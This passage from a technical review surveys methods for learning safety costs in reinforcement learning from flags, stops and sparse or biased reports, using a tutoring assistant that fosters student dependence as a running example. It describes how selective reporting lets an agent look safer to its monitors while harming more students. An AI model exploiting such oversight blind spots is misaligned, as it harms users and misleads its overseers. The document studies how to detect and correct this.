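| Task | No wrong labels | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

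Low and colleagues conclude that TraCeS is robust to moderate noise, which is fair for three of the tasks, but on Hopper it was already well over the limit with 5% of labels wrong. Where safety held up, reward often fell. On AntRun it dropped from 494 to 364 with 10% of labels wrong, because noisy labels made the method more cautious. Random mistakes are also a mild test. Low and colleagues note that TraCeS assumes a judge applies the same standard throughout, and that a judge who gradually becomes stricter might require extra adjustment.

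The number of checkpoints matters more for slow harm, because frequent checks on a student are expensive. The next table shows the average cost as checkpoints become less frequent. The last column is based on 5,000 labelled episodes and the others on 1,000.

| Task | Every 20 steps | Every 40 steps | Every 100 steps | Only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 14.3 | 14.0 | 16.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 21.3 | 28.3 | 22.6 | 50.8 |
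| Hopper | 18.0 | 24.5 | 26.3 | – |
| Walker2d | 22.6 | 29.6 | 28.0 | – |

Ant did just as well with rare checkpoints and earned more reward. The other three tasks exceeded the limit in at least one of the sparser settings. With a label only at the end of each episode, HalfCheetah reached twice the limit despite having five times as many labelled episodes, and its results varied greatly between runs. Of the two other tasks labelled this way, AntRun slightly exceeded the limit, at 26.6, and CarRun stayed well under it, at 6.2.

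Low and colleagues suggest that fewer checkpoints make it harder to tell the steps that cause a violation from those that merely occur in the same episode. Results on Walker2d may be worse because its fastest safe gait is close to the limit, so small errors in the credits matter. A tutor that solves as many exercises as it safely can would have the same problem.

### One test with a human judge

In the only test with human labels, one annotator watched a simulated HalfCheetah and marked whether it fell over within 150 steps. The agent received no reward for running, so the learned cost alone shaped its behaviour. Each method had three training runs, with 100 labelled episodes per run. The annotator then judged ten new episodes from each run without knowing which method had produced them.

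The TraCeS agent stayed upright in 20 of its 30 episodes (66.7%), the RLSF agent in 15 (50.0%) and the baseline agent in 10 (33.3%). The five-episode difference between TraCeS and RLSF could easily be chance, especially since the results varied a lot between runs. The test shows that TraCeS can learn something from 100 human labels, but anyone watching can recognise a fall because it is sudden and obvious. It is much harder for a teacher to decide whether a student has become too dependent.

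### When a person stops the agent

A supervisor who watches the agent can also end an episode as soon as it looks dangerous. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, model this as

$$P(\text{stop}\mid s,\pi)=1-\exp\Big(-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big]\Big).$$

The sum is the cost that the supervisor expects from now on if the agent continues with its policy $\pi$. A larger $\alpha$ makes the supervisor more cautious, and a larger $\gamma$ makes them look further ahead. This $\gamma$ is the supervisor's discount factor and need not equal the agent's. TraCeS also turns a total cost into a probability with an exponential, but its total covers what has already happened. A stop therefore carries information about the supervisor's forecast that a flag does not.

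The learner infers the cost function that best explains both the stops and the episodes that nobody stopped. In a simulated test with five hazards, a program acted as the supervisor and gave 1,000 pieces of feedback. The resulting agent earned about five times as much reward as the best agent trained without feedback.

Poletti and colleagues also asked 100 volunteers to watch nine recorded episodes and say when they would have stopped the agent. The researchers report stopping times for four of the episodes. In three of them, the typical human time was close to the model's prediction for at least one of four values of $\gamma$. This is modest support for the model, since testing four values makes a match more likely.

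Gelo and colleagues use a simpler kind of stop, in which a monitor ends the episode at the first unsafe step. Their method spreads that single cost over the earlier steps, using a technique explained in a later section. It reduced violations roughly fivefold in simulated driving and with a robot arm. Unlike RLSF and TraCeS, which need new episodes and new labels as the policy changes, it learns from a fixed set of records. This would be a great advantage with students, because nobody would have to be taught by a half-trained assistant. However, Gelo and colleagues point out that the costs reflect statistical association, so they identify situations that tend to come before a violation, not necessarily the actions that cause it.

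When harm builds slowly, the value of a stop depends on how far ahead the supervisor looks. Suppose a student is at $x=2$, the assistant is about to go on solving every exercise, and each session from $x=8$ onwards has a cost of 1. With $\alpha=1$, the probability that a supervisor steps in is 73% if $\gamma=0.8$ and 3% if $\gamma=0.5$. The supervisor with $\gamma=0.5$ becomes likely to step in only at $x=7$, where the probability is 63%, and by then stopping the assistant no longer helps the student.

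## When harm labels are rare, missing or selective

Harm labels such as flags and stops can be sparse because reviewers have time for only a few episodes, because few episodes are harmful, or because many harmful episodes go unflagged. Collecting more data of the same kind helps in the first two cases but not in the third.

### One harm in a thousand

Suppose an assistant completes 100,000 tutoring runs, and 100 of them leave the student unable to work alone. That rate, 1 in 1,000, is plausible for serious harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that a conversation could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 were severe cases, though rates were much higher in personal areas such as relationships. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because a single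 transcript rarely shows what happened afterwards.

If reviewers label a random 2,000 of the 100,000 runs, they will find two harmful ones on average, and none about 13% of the time. The test of TraCeS with a human judge used 100 labelled episodes per training run. At this rate of harm, about nine in ten samples of that size would contain no harmful episode to learn from.

Adding reviewers doesn't help if no recorded episode contains the harm. If harm occurs in 1 in 1,000 episodes, the chance that $n$ episodes contain none is $0.999^n$, which is about 5% for $n=3{,}000$. A developer who tests an assistant on 3,000 complete runs and sees no harm can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 1 in 1,000, so as many as 1,000 in a million students could still be harmed.

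Rare harm also makes flags unreliable. Take a reviewer, human or automatic, who flags 95% of harmful runs (the *sensitivity*) and correctly passes 99% of harmless ones (the *specificity*):

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flags (about 9%) are right. If a second reviewer with the same accuracy checks the flagged runs, about 90 true flags and 10 false ones remain, so 90% are right. But this assumes that the two reviewers make independent mistakes, and both may well misjudge the same misleading conversation.

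A learned cost can tolerate many false flags if they are random. In this example, a harmless step has about a 1% chance of appearing in a flagged run, and a step that always leads to harm has a 95% chance, so RLSF would still separate them by comparing flagged and accepted runs. False flags are a bigger problem when they cluster. For example, if a reviewer flagged every late-night session, the learner would treat working late as forbidden.

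### Choosing which episodes to label

When labels are limited, a learner can request the ones likely to be most informative. RLSF requests a label for an episode if it contains enough states that no labelled episode has contained. To recognise new states among continuous measurements, it multiplies each state's numbers by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results. Similar states usually get the same string of signs, so RLSF can judge novelty by counting how often each string has occurred. New states become rarer as the policy stabilises, so the number of requests falls without a preset schedule. Chirra and colleagues compared this rule with choosing episodes at random and with choosing those where the classifier's predictions for individual steps were least certain. The novelty rule gave the best results, with about 1,950 queries against 2,000 for the others, though each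 method had only three training runs.

TraCeS picks the episodes whose estimated cost is least stable. For each step, its network outputs a distribution of possible costs $\tilde c_t$ instead of a single number. Low and colleagues divide the standard deviation of an episode's total cost by its mean:

$$\text{score}(\tau)=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t \mathrm{Var}(\tilde c_t)}}{\sum_t \mathbb{E}[\tilde c_t]} .$$

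An episode with an estimated cost of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 0.5, so it goes to the judge before an episode with a cost of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, which scores 0.25. The score's only measure of uncertainty is the spread that the network predicts, so a harmful episode may never go to the judge if the network's estimate is wrong but its predicted spread is small.

Both rules can miss slow harm. If the record includes the student's dependence $x$, the first run to reach $x=3$ contains a new state, so RLSF can select it for labeling. If the record includes only the exercises and answers, a run that creates dependence may look just like the others. For steps with equal means and variances, the TraCeS score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so a relationship of 2,000 sessions scores a tenth as much as one of 20. Unless the designer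 corrects for length, the longest relationships would be labeled last.

Selection can also make harm look more common than it is. If half of the selected episodes are harmful, harm could still be very rare overall. A designer can correct for this if every episode had a known, nonzero chance of selection, but a rule that always selects the highest-scoring episodes gives most episodes no chance.

### Guarantees from yes-or-no labels

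Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, choose questions in a way that supports a proof. Their algorithm, SABRE, starts with a set of candidate safety rules and one policy that is known to be safe, such as a cleaning robot standing still. It then repeats these steps:

1. Discard every candidate rule that contradicts a label.
2. Allow the agent only the known safe policy and policies that all remaining rules approve.
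3. Within those limits, train the agent to reach states where the remaining rules disagree.
4. Between episodes, ask whether the disputed actions in those states are safe.

At the end, SABRE trains a policy for the real task under the same limits. If the true rule is among the candidates and every label is correct, the agent never takes an unsafe action, even during training. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its total reward is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's. For episodes of $H$ steps with $A$ possible actions, and leaving out smaller logarithmic factors, the bounds are

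$$n_{\text{labels}}\le\tilde O\Big(A\,H^2\,d\,\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\,\log\tfrac1\delta\Big),\qquad
n_{\text{episodes}}\le\tilde O\Big(\tfrac{H^4 d}{\varepsilon}\log\tfrac1\delta+H\,d_\Pi\,n_{\text{alg}}\Big).$$

Here $d$ combines several measures of how complicated the environment and the candidate rules are, and $d_\Pi$ is the environment's part of it. The number $n_{\text{alg}}$ is how many episodes the underlying learning algorithm needs to reach an accuracy of about $\varepsilon/H^2$. The label bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller multiplies the first term of the episode bound by ten, but only adds a constant to the logarithm in the label bound. Doubling the episode length quadruples the label bound.

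In a small test with five-step episodes, SABRE needed labels for only about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered in 7,000 episodes. It took no unsafe actions and ended with a nearly optimal policy.

The conditions are hard to meet with people. SABRE discards any rule that contradicts a label, so one wrong answer from a teacher can eliminate the true rule. It also needs a safe action in every state that the agent can reach. The tutoring example has no safe action at $x=3$ or above, so the labels would have to mark solving at $x=2$ as unsafe, even though the student still seems fine.

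Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, raise the same objection with a racing driver who is one metre from a wall at 100 km/h. They require all the remaining actions in an episode to be safe together:

$$\Pr\big(\text{every action from step } t \text{ to step } T \text{ is safe}\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

Their algorithm, LoBiSaRL, predicts safety from a score, a weighted sum of known features of the state and action. It makes a cautious estimate $\ell$ of the present score and subtracts $F$, the most the score could fall before the episode ends. The agent may act only if $\ell-F\ge z$, where $z$ is the lowest acceptable score. Under the paper's assumptions, the long-term guarantee then holds with probability at least $1-\Delta$, where $\Delta$ allows for errors in learning the score from labels.

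Small risks add up over an episode. If each of 20 sessions is independently safe with probability 0.99, all 20 are safe only 82% of the time. Raising that to 90% requires a probability of about 0.995 per session. The allowance $F$ also grows with the number of steps left, even if the agent changes as little as possible. Over hundreds of sessions, the required margin could become so large that no action satisfies it.

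In 100 random grid worlds, LoBiSaRL took no unsafe actions and earned 76% of the reward of an agent that ignored safety. A version that checked only the current step earned 86% but averaged 3.3 unsafe actions. Both versions learn from labels whose errors average out to zero. Labels that err in both directions can meet this condition, but it fails when people don't report harm they suffered, because missing reports always make behaviour look safer than it is.

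### Learning from reports alone

Most AI systems in use will never have a teacher who checks every run. Their designers have complaints, and a large number of episodes about which nobody complained. *Positive-unlabelled learning* treats those other episodes as unknown instead of safe. The standard result comes from Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. Let $x$ now stand for everything recorded about an episode. If people flag only harmful episodes, and flag each of them with the same probability $q$, then

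$$P(\text{flag}\mid x)=q\,P(\text{harm}\mid x).$$

A learner can therefore train an ordinary classifier to predict flags and divide its output by $q$. Suppose $q=0.2$ and people flag 10% of runs of a certain kind. Then half of those runs are harmful, and an unflagged one is harmful with probability 0.44. Without knowing $q$, the learner can still rank runs by how likely they are to be harmful, because dividing every probability by the same number doesn't change their order.

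Ignoring $q$ can make a harmful step look safe. With $q=0.2$, a step that always leads to harm occurs in four unflagged episodes for every flagged one. RLSF compares the two counts, so it would set the step's cost to zero. Lowering the threshold for $P(\text{flag}\mid x)$ from one half to $q/2$, here 0.1, corrects this.

Elkan and Noto estimate $q$ by averaging the classifier's output over held-out flagged episodes. In an artificial example where the true value was 0.2, they obtained 0.193 from only 20 flagged cases. This works if the record of an episode is enough to tell whether harm occurred, because the chance of a flag in a clearly harmful episode is then $q$. In general, as *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) explains, the data do not determine $q$, since flags can be scarce either because harm is rare or because people rarely report it. For example, 20 flags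 could come from 20 harms that were all reported or from 200 harms of which people reported one in ten.

The formula also assumes there are no false flags, which made up 91% of all flags in the table above. If people flag harmless episodes at a constant rate $f$, lower than $q$, the right-hand side becomes $f+(q-f)P(\text{harm}\mid x)$. The ranking stays the same, but dividing by $q$ no longer gives the probability of harm.

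Constraint learning can use the same idea with the roles reversed. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (Peng and Billard, 2024) uses the states an expert visited, which must be safe, as the labelled examples. The unlabelled examples come from a learner that earned more reward than the expert and so probably broke a constraint somewhere. A constant labelling rate here means that the expert and the learner visit the safe states in similar proportions.

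A follow-up, *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024), drops this condition as potentially unrealistic. Its method treats a state as forbidden if the state is further than a set distance from anything the expert did, then trains a classifier on those states and the demonstrations. When the hidden constraint was a speed limit for a robot arm, the resulting policy broke the limit in 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% for Anwar and colleagues' 2021 algorithm. In a task with obstacles, the method found 94% of the forbidden region, but only 48% of the area it marked as forbidden was actually forbidden.

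The results depend strongly on the chosen distance, so the method replaces an assumption about reporting with one about distance. That assumption suits obstacles better than dependence, because a session that makes a student more dependent may be almost identical to a harmless one.

### When the most harmed complain least

A constant $q$ is doubtful for harm in a relationship. A student who has come to rely on the assistant may be grateful, not notice the loss, or worry that complaining would mean losing access. The chance of a report then falls as the harm grows.

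In an invented example, two tutoring styles are each used in 1,000 runs. In the first, the tutor solves every exercise, which makes 200 students dependent, but only 5% of them (10 students) complain. In the second, the tutor gives no hints, which makes 40 students so discouraged that they give up, and half of them (20 students) complain.

| Style | Harmful runs | Flagged runs | True harm rate | Rate inferred with constant $q$ |
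|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything | 200 | 10 | 20% | 8% |
| Refuses all hints | 40 | 20 | 4% | 16% |

In the last column, the learner uses the correct overall reporting rate of 12.5% (30 flags for 240 harms). It still estimates that refusing hints is twice as harmful as solving everything, although solving everything is actually five times as harmful. The order reverses because harms from refusing hints are ten times as likely to be reported, which outweighs the fivefold difference in harm rates. More runs would make the flag rates more precise but would not change the conclusion.

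An agent trained on this cost would move from refusing hints towards solving exercises. As it did, the share of flagged runs would fall from 2% to 1%, while the share of harmed students would rise from 4% to 20%. A developer who tracked only complaints would think the assistant had become safer.

The developer also could not discover the mistake from the flags. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) is about checking whether $q$ is constant, but a constant $q$ of 12.5% with harm rates of 8% and 16% would produce exactly the flags in this example. Any check would need a further assumption about what harmful runs look like.

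There is some evidence that users' approval is a poor substitute for a safety label. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Some users later regretted sending messages that the assistant had written for them, so a rating given at the time can differ from one given later. These results do not measure $q$ directly, because the ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and the study counts loss of skill as harm only when it affects judgement or the ability to act on one's values.

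Trends in voluntary feedback can be hard to interpret. In the same study, these conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users had given feedback on. Sharma and colleagues list changes in who gives feedback and in how much users trust AI as possible explanations.

Recent methods let the reporting rate vary. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies signals such as copying an answer. People often copy good answers to factual questions but seldom copy good replies in casual conversation, so not copying is a stronger sign of dislike for a factual answer than for a casual reply. The method trains one network to predict whether the user liked a reply and another to predict whether the user would act on that preference. It improved reward models in tests that simulated missing feedback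 on three existing datasets.

However, the paper's proof that the method is unbiased assumes that its estimates of these hidden probabilities are already correct. The data show only the product of the two probabilities, so the networks would fit the data equally well if they swapped outputs. In complaint data, a 1% flag rate could mean that 20% of cases are harmful and 5% of those are reported, or that 5% are harmful and 20% of those are reported. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* notes that existing methods for biased labels either have to estimate the reporting rate for each example or make overly restrictive assumptions about it. The method it proposes still relies on an assumption, though a more general one.

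### What random audits would add

An audit checks randomly chosen runs and measures harm without relying on the person to report it. For a tutoring assistant, this could be a test that the student takes without the assistant. If auditors checked 200 runs of each style in the example, they would expect to find about 40 harmed students (20%) under the first style and 8 (4%) under the second. The 95% margins of error would be roughly 5.5 and 2.7 percentage points, small enough to rank the two styles correctly. Comparing the audits with the flags would also show how often harmed students complain.

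When harm is rare, purely random audits mostly check harmless runs, so a designer can audit suspicious runs more often and correct for the uneven sampling afterwards. In the earlier example of 100,000 runs with 100 harms, suppose a model flags 5,000 suspicious runs that contain 60 of the harms. Auditors check 1,000 of these, or one in five, and 1,000 of the other 95,000, or one in 95. They expect to find 12 harms among the suspicious runs, compared with two in a purely random sample of 2,000. To estimate the total, they count each harm found among the suspicious runs as 5 and each harm found among the others as 95. These weights offset the different chances of being checked, so the estimate is correct on average.

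The estimate for the remaining runs is still unreliable. About two times in three, the audit finds none of the 40 harms there, and the estimated total comes to about 60 instead of 100. But leaving those runs out of the audit would be worse, because it could then never reveal a kind of harm that the model fails to detect.

Some simpler additions don't solve the problem. Showing a prominent complaint button to a random half of users would reveal how much the button increases reporting, but not how many harmed people in either group still don't report it. Asking random users whether they feel dependent has a similar weakness if dependent users are less likely to answer, or to answer accurately. Even an unaided test misses students who refuse to take it, and if the most dependent students refuse most often, the results are biased again. An audit can also miss harm that hasn't developed yet. Auditors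 would need to keep checking after each change to the assistant, because its behaviour can affect both the harm and people's willingness to report it.

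## Harms that depend on history or on what the agent cannot see

An audit can establish that students have lost their independence, but a learning algorithm still has to turn that finding into a cost. Most of the cost functions discussed so far are *Markovian*, meaning that they depend only on the current state and action. Such a function can represent the harm of a collision, but it can represent a harm that builds up over time only if the state records how much has accumulated.

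Suppose the record of the tutoring example contains only whether the assistant solved or coached in each session. Here are three ways to spend 20 sessions:

| Schedule | Exercises solved | Highest dependence $x$ | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve three in a row, then coach | 3 | 20 | Yes |
| Solve three, with coaching in between | 3 | 1 | No |
| Solve and coach alternately | 10 | 1 | No |

The top two schedules contain the same steps in a different order. Any Markovian cost gives both the same total, $3\,c(\text{solve})+17\,c(\text{coach})$, so no budget can permit one and forbid the other. (With a discount factor, a session's contribution to the total also depends on its date, but still not on what preceded it.) Counting solved exercises is even worse, because it gives the harmless third schedule more than three times the cost of the harmful first one.

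Adding the whole history to the state would make any cost Markovian. But then hardly any two students would ever be in the same state, and the learner could not apply what it learned from one to another. It needs a short summary of the past, and what the summary must contain depends on the harm:

| Type of harm | Example | What the state needs |
|---|---|---|
| Additive total | Too many solved exercises in a term | A running total |
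| Stock that builds and recovers | Dependence on the assistant | The current level, or a latent state that estimates it |
| Order effect | Betraying a student's trust after earning it | A sequence model or automaton that tracks what has happened so far |

A *latent state* is an unmeasured quantity that a model estimates from the record. Liu and colleagues note that a constraint can also apply to a whole trajectory, with a sequence model assigning it a cost that isn't a sum of per-step costs.

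### Keeping a running total

An additive total is the easiest case, because each step's cost is still Markovian. The agent only needs the total if every episode must stay within the limit, and not just the average. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget $z$ to the state. It starts at the full budget $b$ and changes after every step:

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma},\qquad z_0=b .$$

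With no discount ($\gamma=1$), $z$ starts at 4 for a tutor who may solve four exercises. It falls by 1 with each solved exercise, and the tutor must coach once it reaches 0. With $\gamma=0.9$, the first solved exercise takes $z$ from 4 to 3.33, because later costs count for less and the remaining budget covers more of them. The method replaces the usual objective with a large penalty whenever $z$ is negative, and ordinary reinforcement learning can then solve the problem. The best policy depends on both $s$ and $z$. Since the budget is only the starting value of $z$, Sootla and colleagues could also train one policy for a range of budgets.

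However, the designer must already know the cost, and the costs are never negative, so a spent budget never recovers. Even if coaching had a cost of −1, the total would not measure dependence, because dependence can't fall below 0. If a tutor coached ten times and then solved ten exercises in a row, the total would end at 0, but the student would reach $x=3$ after the third solved exercise.

### When the record leaves out dependence

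Now suppose a teacher reviews 100 runs of 20 sessions, again without a record of $x$. In ten runs the assistant solved 12 exercises, and the teacher flagged them all. In the other 90 it solved six, and the teacher accepted them all. RLSF estimates how safe a step is from how often it occurs in accepted and flagged runs:

$$p^*(\text{solve})=\frac{90\times 6}{90\times 6+10\times 12}=\frac{540}{660}\approx 0.82,\qquad
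p^*(\text{coach})=\frac{90\times 14}{90\times 14+10\times 8}=\frac{1260}{1340}\approx 0.94 .$$

Both values are above one half, so the learned cost is zero for both actions. The cost does not reflect the harm, although the flagged runs contain twice as many solved exercises as the accepted ones. An agent trained on this cost would solve all 20 exercises and harm every student.

More runs in the same proportions would not change the 0.82. If the learner gave the flagged runs nine times as much weight, so that both groups counted equally, $p^*(\text{solve})$ would fall to 0.33 and every solved exercise would have a cost of 1. With a budget of nine, that cost would separate these 100 runs correctly, but it would still allow three solved exercises in a row.

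Chirra and colleagues proved that the cost learned by RLSF never understates the true cost, but their proof assumes that some steps are unsafe in themselves and that the judge flags a segment exactly when it contains one of them. Under this rule, solving and coaching must both be safe because they occur in accepted runs, so the teacher would have had nothing to flag. The teacher gave ten flags, so the guarantee does not apply here. Chirra and colleagues considered letting judges flag a segment by the number of unsafe states in it, but decided against it because people would label less consistently. Their choice excludes harms that arise only from repetition.

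Adding $x$ to the state changes the result. Suppose that in each accepted run the assistant solved two exercises, coached twice, repeated this pattern twice more and coached for the remaining eight sessions. In each flagged run it solved the first 12 exercises and then coached. The totals are the same as before, but the learner can now separate the steps by level:

| Step | Times in accepted runs | Times in flagged runs | $p^*$ | Learned cost |
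|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve at $x=0$ | 270 | 10 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Solve at $x=1$ | 270 | 10 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Coach at $x=0$, 1 or 2 | 1,260 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Solve at $x=2$ | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Solve at $x=3$ to 11 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 1 |
| Coach at $x=12$ to 19 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that avoids these costs coaches at $x=2$, so it can solve 11 exercises in 20 sessions without harming anyone. The flags and formula are unchanged, and only the record is different.

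### Learning a summary of the past

Real records do not contain a column for dependence, so the learner has to construct one. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, describe the general problem with a hidden state $h$ that follows its own rule:

$$h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t).$$

Each step's score depends on $h$ as well as on the visible state and action. The rule for $x$ in the tutoring example is an example of $\delta$. The learner must infer both $\delta$ and the scores from labels on whole trajectories.

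Early and colleagues used recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. In one task, an agent must pick up a key before a treasure has any value. In another, the treasure is worth more the longer the agent stays in a charging zone. The recorded state contains only the agent's position. The networks accurately reconstructed the hidden states and step rewards from a numerical score for each trajectory. Agents trained with these networks did at least as well as agents that saw the true hidden state. But a program produced the scores, and the researchers gave the network a memory of two numbers because they knew that was enough to describe the hidden state.

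The same approach works with yes-or-no safety labels. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, a forerunner of TraCeS, Low and Kumar (2024) trained a recurrent network to predict whether a trajectory was safe. They tested it on nine control tasks whose safety rules depended on the recent past. In three, a simulated robot had to keep its average speed over a window of recent steps (50 for the two-legged Walker2D) below a limit. In others, a ball or car could spend no more than 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone.

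For each task, they collected about 400,000 trajectories from an agent learning without constraints and labelled them with a script. The network classified 97–99% of trajectories correctly. A policy trained with the network then had to obey the true rule throughout at least 90% of its episodes. On the robot, ball and car tasks, the policy learned to behave safely while still earning a good reward, whereas the unconstrained agent earned more but broke the rules.

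The policy, like the cost function, needs the summary. When Low and Kumar withheld it from the policy and the networks that estimate future reward and safety, results were worse on Walker2D, Hopper and one of the car tasks. Results were still decent on almost all tasks, perhaps because the current state often gives clues about the past.

In the tutoring example, an agent that sees only the current exercise gets no such clues, so it has to solve with the same probability in every session. If that probability is one half, it solves ten exercises on average, and about 74% of students reach $x=3$ by session 15 and $x=8$ by session 20. An agent that knows $x$ can solve 11 exercises without harming anyone.

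These experiments still differ greatly from cases where people are harmed slowly. The longest window has 50 steps, and no school could label 400,000 runs. The rules also concern speed and position, which the state already contains, so the network only had to remember them, not infer a quantity missing from the record.

Recovery is also a problem for methods that treat violations as irreversible, as both this one and TraCeS do. In the speed tasks, an episode that once exceeded the limit remains unsafe even if the average later falls. A teacher can label dependence the same way by answering "Has this student ever been unable to work alone?" instead of "Is the student unable to work alone now?" The first question fits Low and colleagues' assumption, but once the answer is yes, nothing the assistant does can change it, so later steps get almost no cost. An agent trained on these labels would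 have no reason to help a student recover.

### Rules about order

Some harms depend on the order of events. For example, revealing a secret does a different kind of damage after a student has learned to trust the assistant. An automaton can represent this with three states: no trust yet, trust earned, and trust betrayed. Revealing the secret has a high cost in the "trust earned" state and a lower cost in the "no trust yet" state.

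*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) tests a simple rule of this type, in which an agent crossing between opposite corners of a square must visit a third corner on the way. A reward that scores each step separately cannot express this rule, because the last step is the same on a permitted route and on a forbidden one. The method treats a whole trajectory that breaks the rule as a negative example. The filter for its training data checks whether the agent visited the required corner, so whoever writes the filter must already know the rule.

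Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, learn such rules from demonstrations. Their method writes each candidate rule as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". One rule in their tests was "always avoid red, and avoid blue until you reach green". The method alternates between two steps:

1. A genetic algorithm combines and mutates formulas. It favours short ones that many of the learner's earlier trajectories break, and gives a score of zero to any formula that a demonstration breaks.
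2. The method converts the best formula into an automaton, adds the automaton's current node to the state, and trains a policy to earn reward while obeying the formula.

The added node makes the rule Markovian again. Entering a blue region is forbidden at the node "green not reached yet" and allowed at the node "green reached", so the agent needs only its position and the current node.

Cho and colleagues learned rules from 20 demonstrations for each of two navigation tasks, and from 100 each for wiping a surface and inserting a peg into a shallow hole. They then applied the rules in new environments. Their method had the lowest violation rate in every task. The comparison methods, including those of Anwar, Jang and Kim and their colleagues, broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of trajectories, except for one imitation method, which often got stuck at the start of the wiping task.

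The new method still broke the rule in 63.3% of trajectories on the peg task, although most of these violations were small. Much of this failure probably came from training the policy, where the Lagrange multiplier lets the agent trade some violations for reward, rather than from errors in the learned formula. In one example from each task, an average of 7.8% of the trajectories that fully obeyed the learned formula broke the true rule, ranging from none in wiping to 18.5% for visiting red, green and blue in order.

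An advantage of a formula is that a teacher could read it and object to it. But every method in the comparison received the measurements that the true rule uses, such as the distance to the nearest blue region, and a rule about trust would need a measurement of trust. As with Scobee and Sastry's method, a single careless demonstration eliminates the true rule.

Two papers on *reward machines*, automata whose reward depends on the current node, examine what can be inferred from demonstrations about an expert's memory. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) uses the fact that if an expert behaves differently in the same visible state after two histories, those histories must lead to different nodes. For example, if a tutor solves an exercise for one student and coaches another through it, the tutor must be keeping track of something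 about the students' histories. A solver then finds the smallest machine that keeps all such pairs of histories apart.

The method recovers the true machine only up to *policy equivalence*, so the machine it learns may differ from the true one but produce exactly the same behaviour. It also needs the expert's choices after every possible history up to a certain length. In the 2025 paper, somebody has to specify which events matter. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) also learn which events matter in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*. They prove that histories of length $S u^2$ are enough, where $S$ is the number of visible states and $u$ is an upper limit on the number of nodes.

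If the visible state is only whether the last exercise was solved or coached, and the machine has four nodes ($x=0$, 1, 2, and 3 or more), the sufficient length is $2\times 4^2=32$ sessions. There are over four billion histories of that length. This is a worst case, and the method in the 2026 paper needs less data because it queries only useful extensions of the histories it already has. But Shehab and colleagues tested that method only in grid worlds, and both papers assume that the expert knows the current node, so neither covers a tutor who is unaware of the dependence.

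### Learning from intensive care records

The most realistic test of a history-dependent constraint uses records of intensive care patients from the MIMIC-III database. In *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) studied the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the agent chooses doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Physicians gave different doses to patients with the same current measurements. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the patients' histories, but differences between physicians or facts missing from the record could also explain it.

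Their Constraint Transformer processes a treatment in order, so the cost of each step can depend on everything before it. A further layer uses the whole sequence to weight each step's contribution to the total. The training data contained no harm labels, so Fang and colleagues treated all the physicians' decisions as safe. For unsafe examples, they trained a model to imitate the treatments and patients' responses, then used it to generate treatments with an unrealistically high target reward, assuming that an agent would have to break constraints to reach it. They trained the cost function to score the generated treatments high and the real ones low.

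Fang and colleagues had no true constraint to check the result against, so they used indirect evidence. Patients with higher learned costs died more often, and this relationship disappeared without the layer that weights the steps. They conclude that the cost reflects the quality of medical decisions. However, the cost also rose with measures of how ill the patient was, and sicker patients die more often even with the best treatment.

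The main test used equal numbers of patients who survived and who died, and ranked them by how close their actual doses were to the policy's recommendations. The score is the share of patients in the closer half who survived, so a random ranking would score 50%.

| Policy | Fluids | Vasopressors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm from earlier sepsis research | 51.0% | 51.5% | 51.2% |
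| Sequence model without a cost | 56.5% | 62.5% | 58.9% |
| Sequence model with the learned cost | 57.2% | 65.2% | 60.0% |

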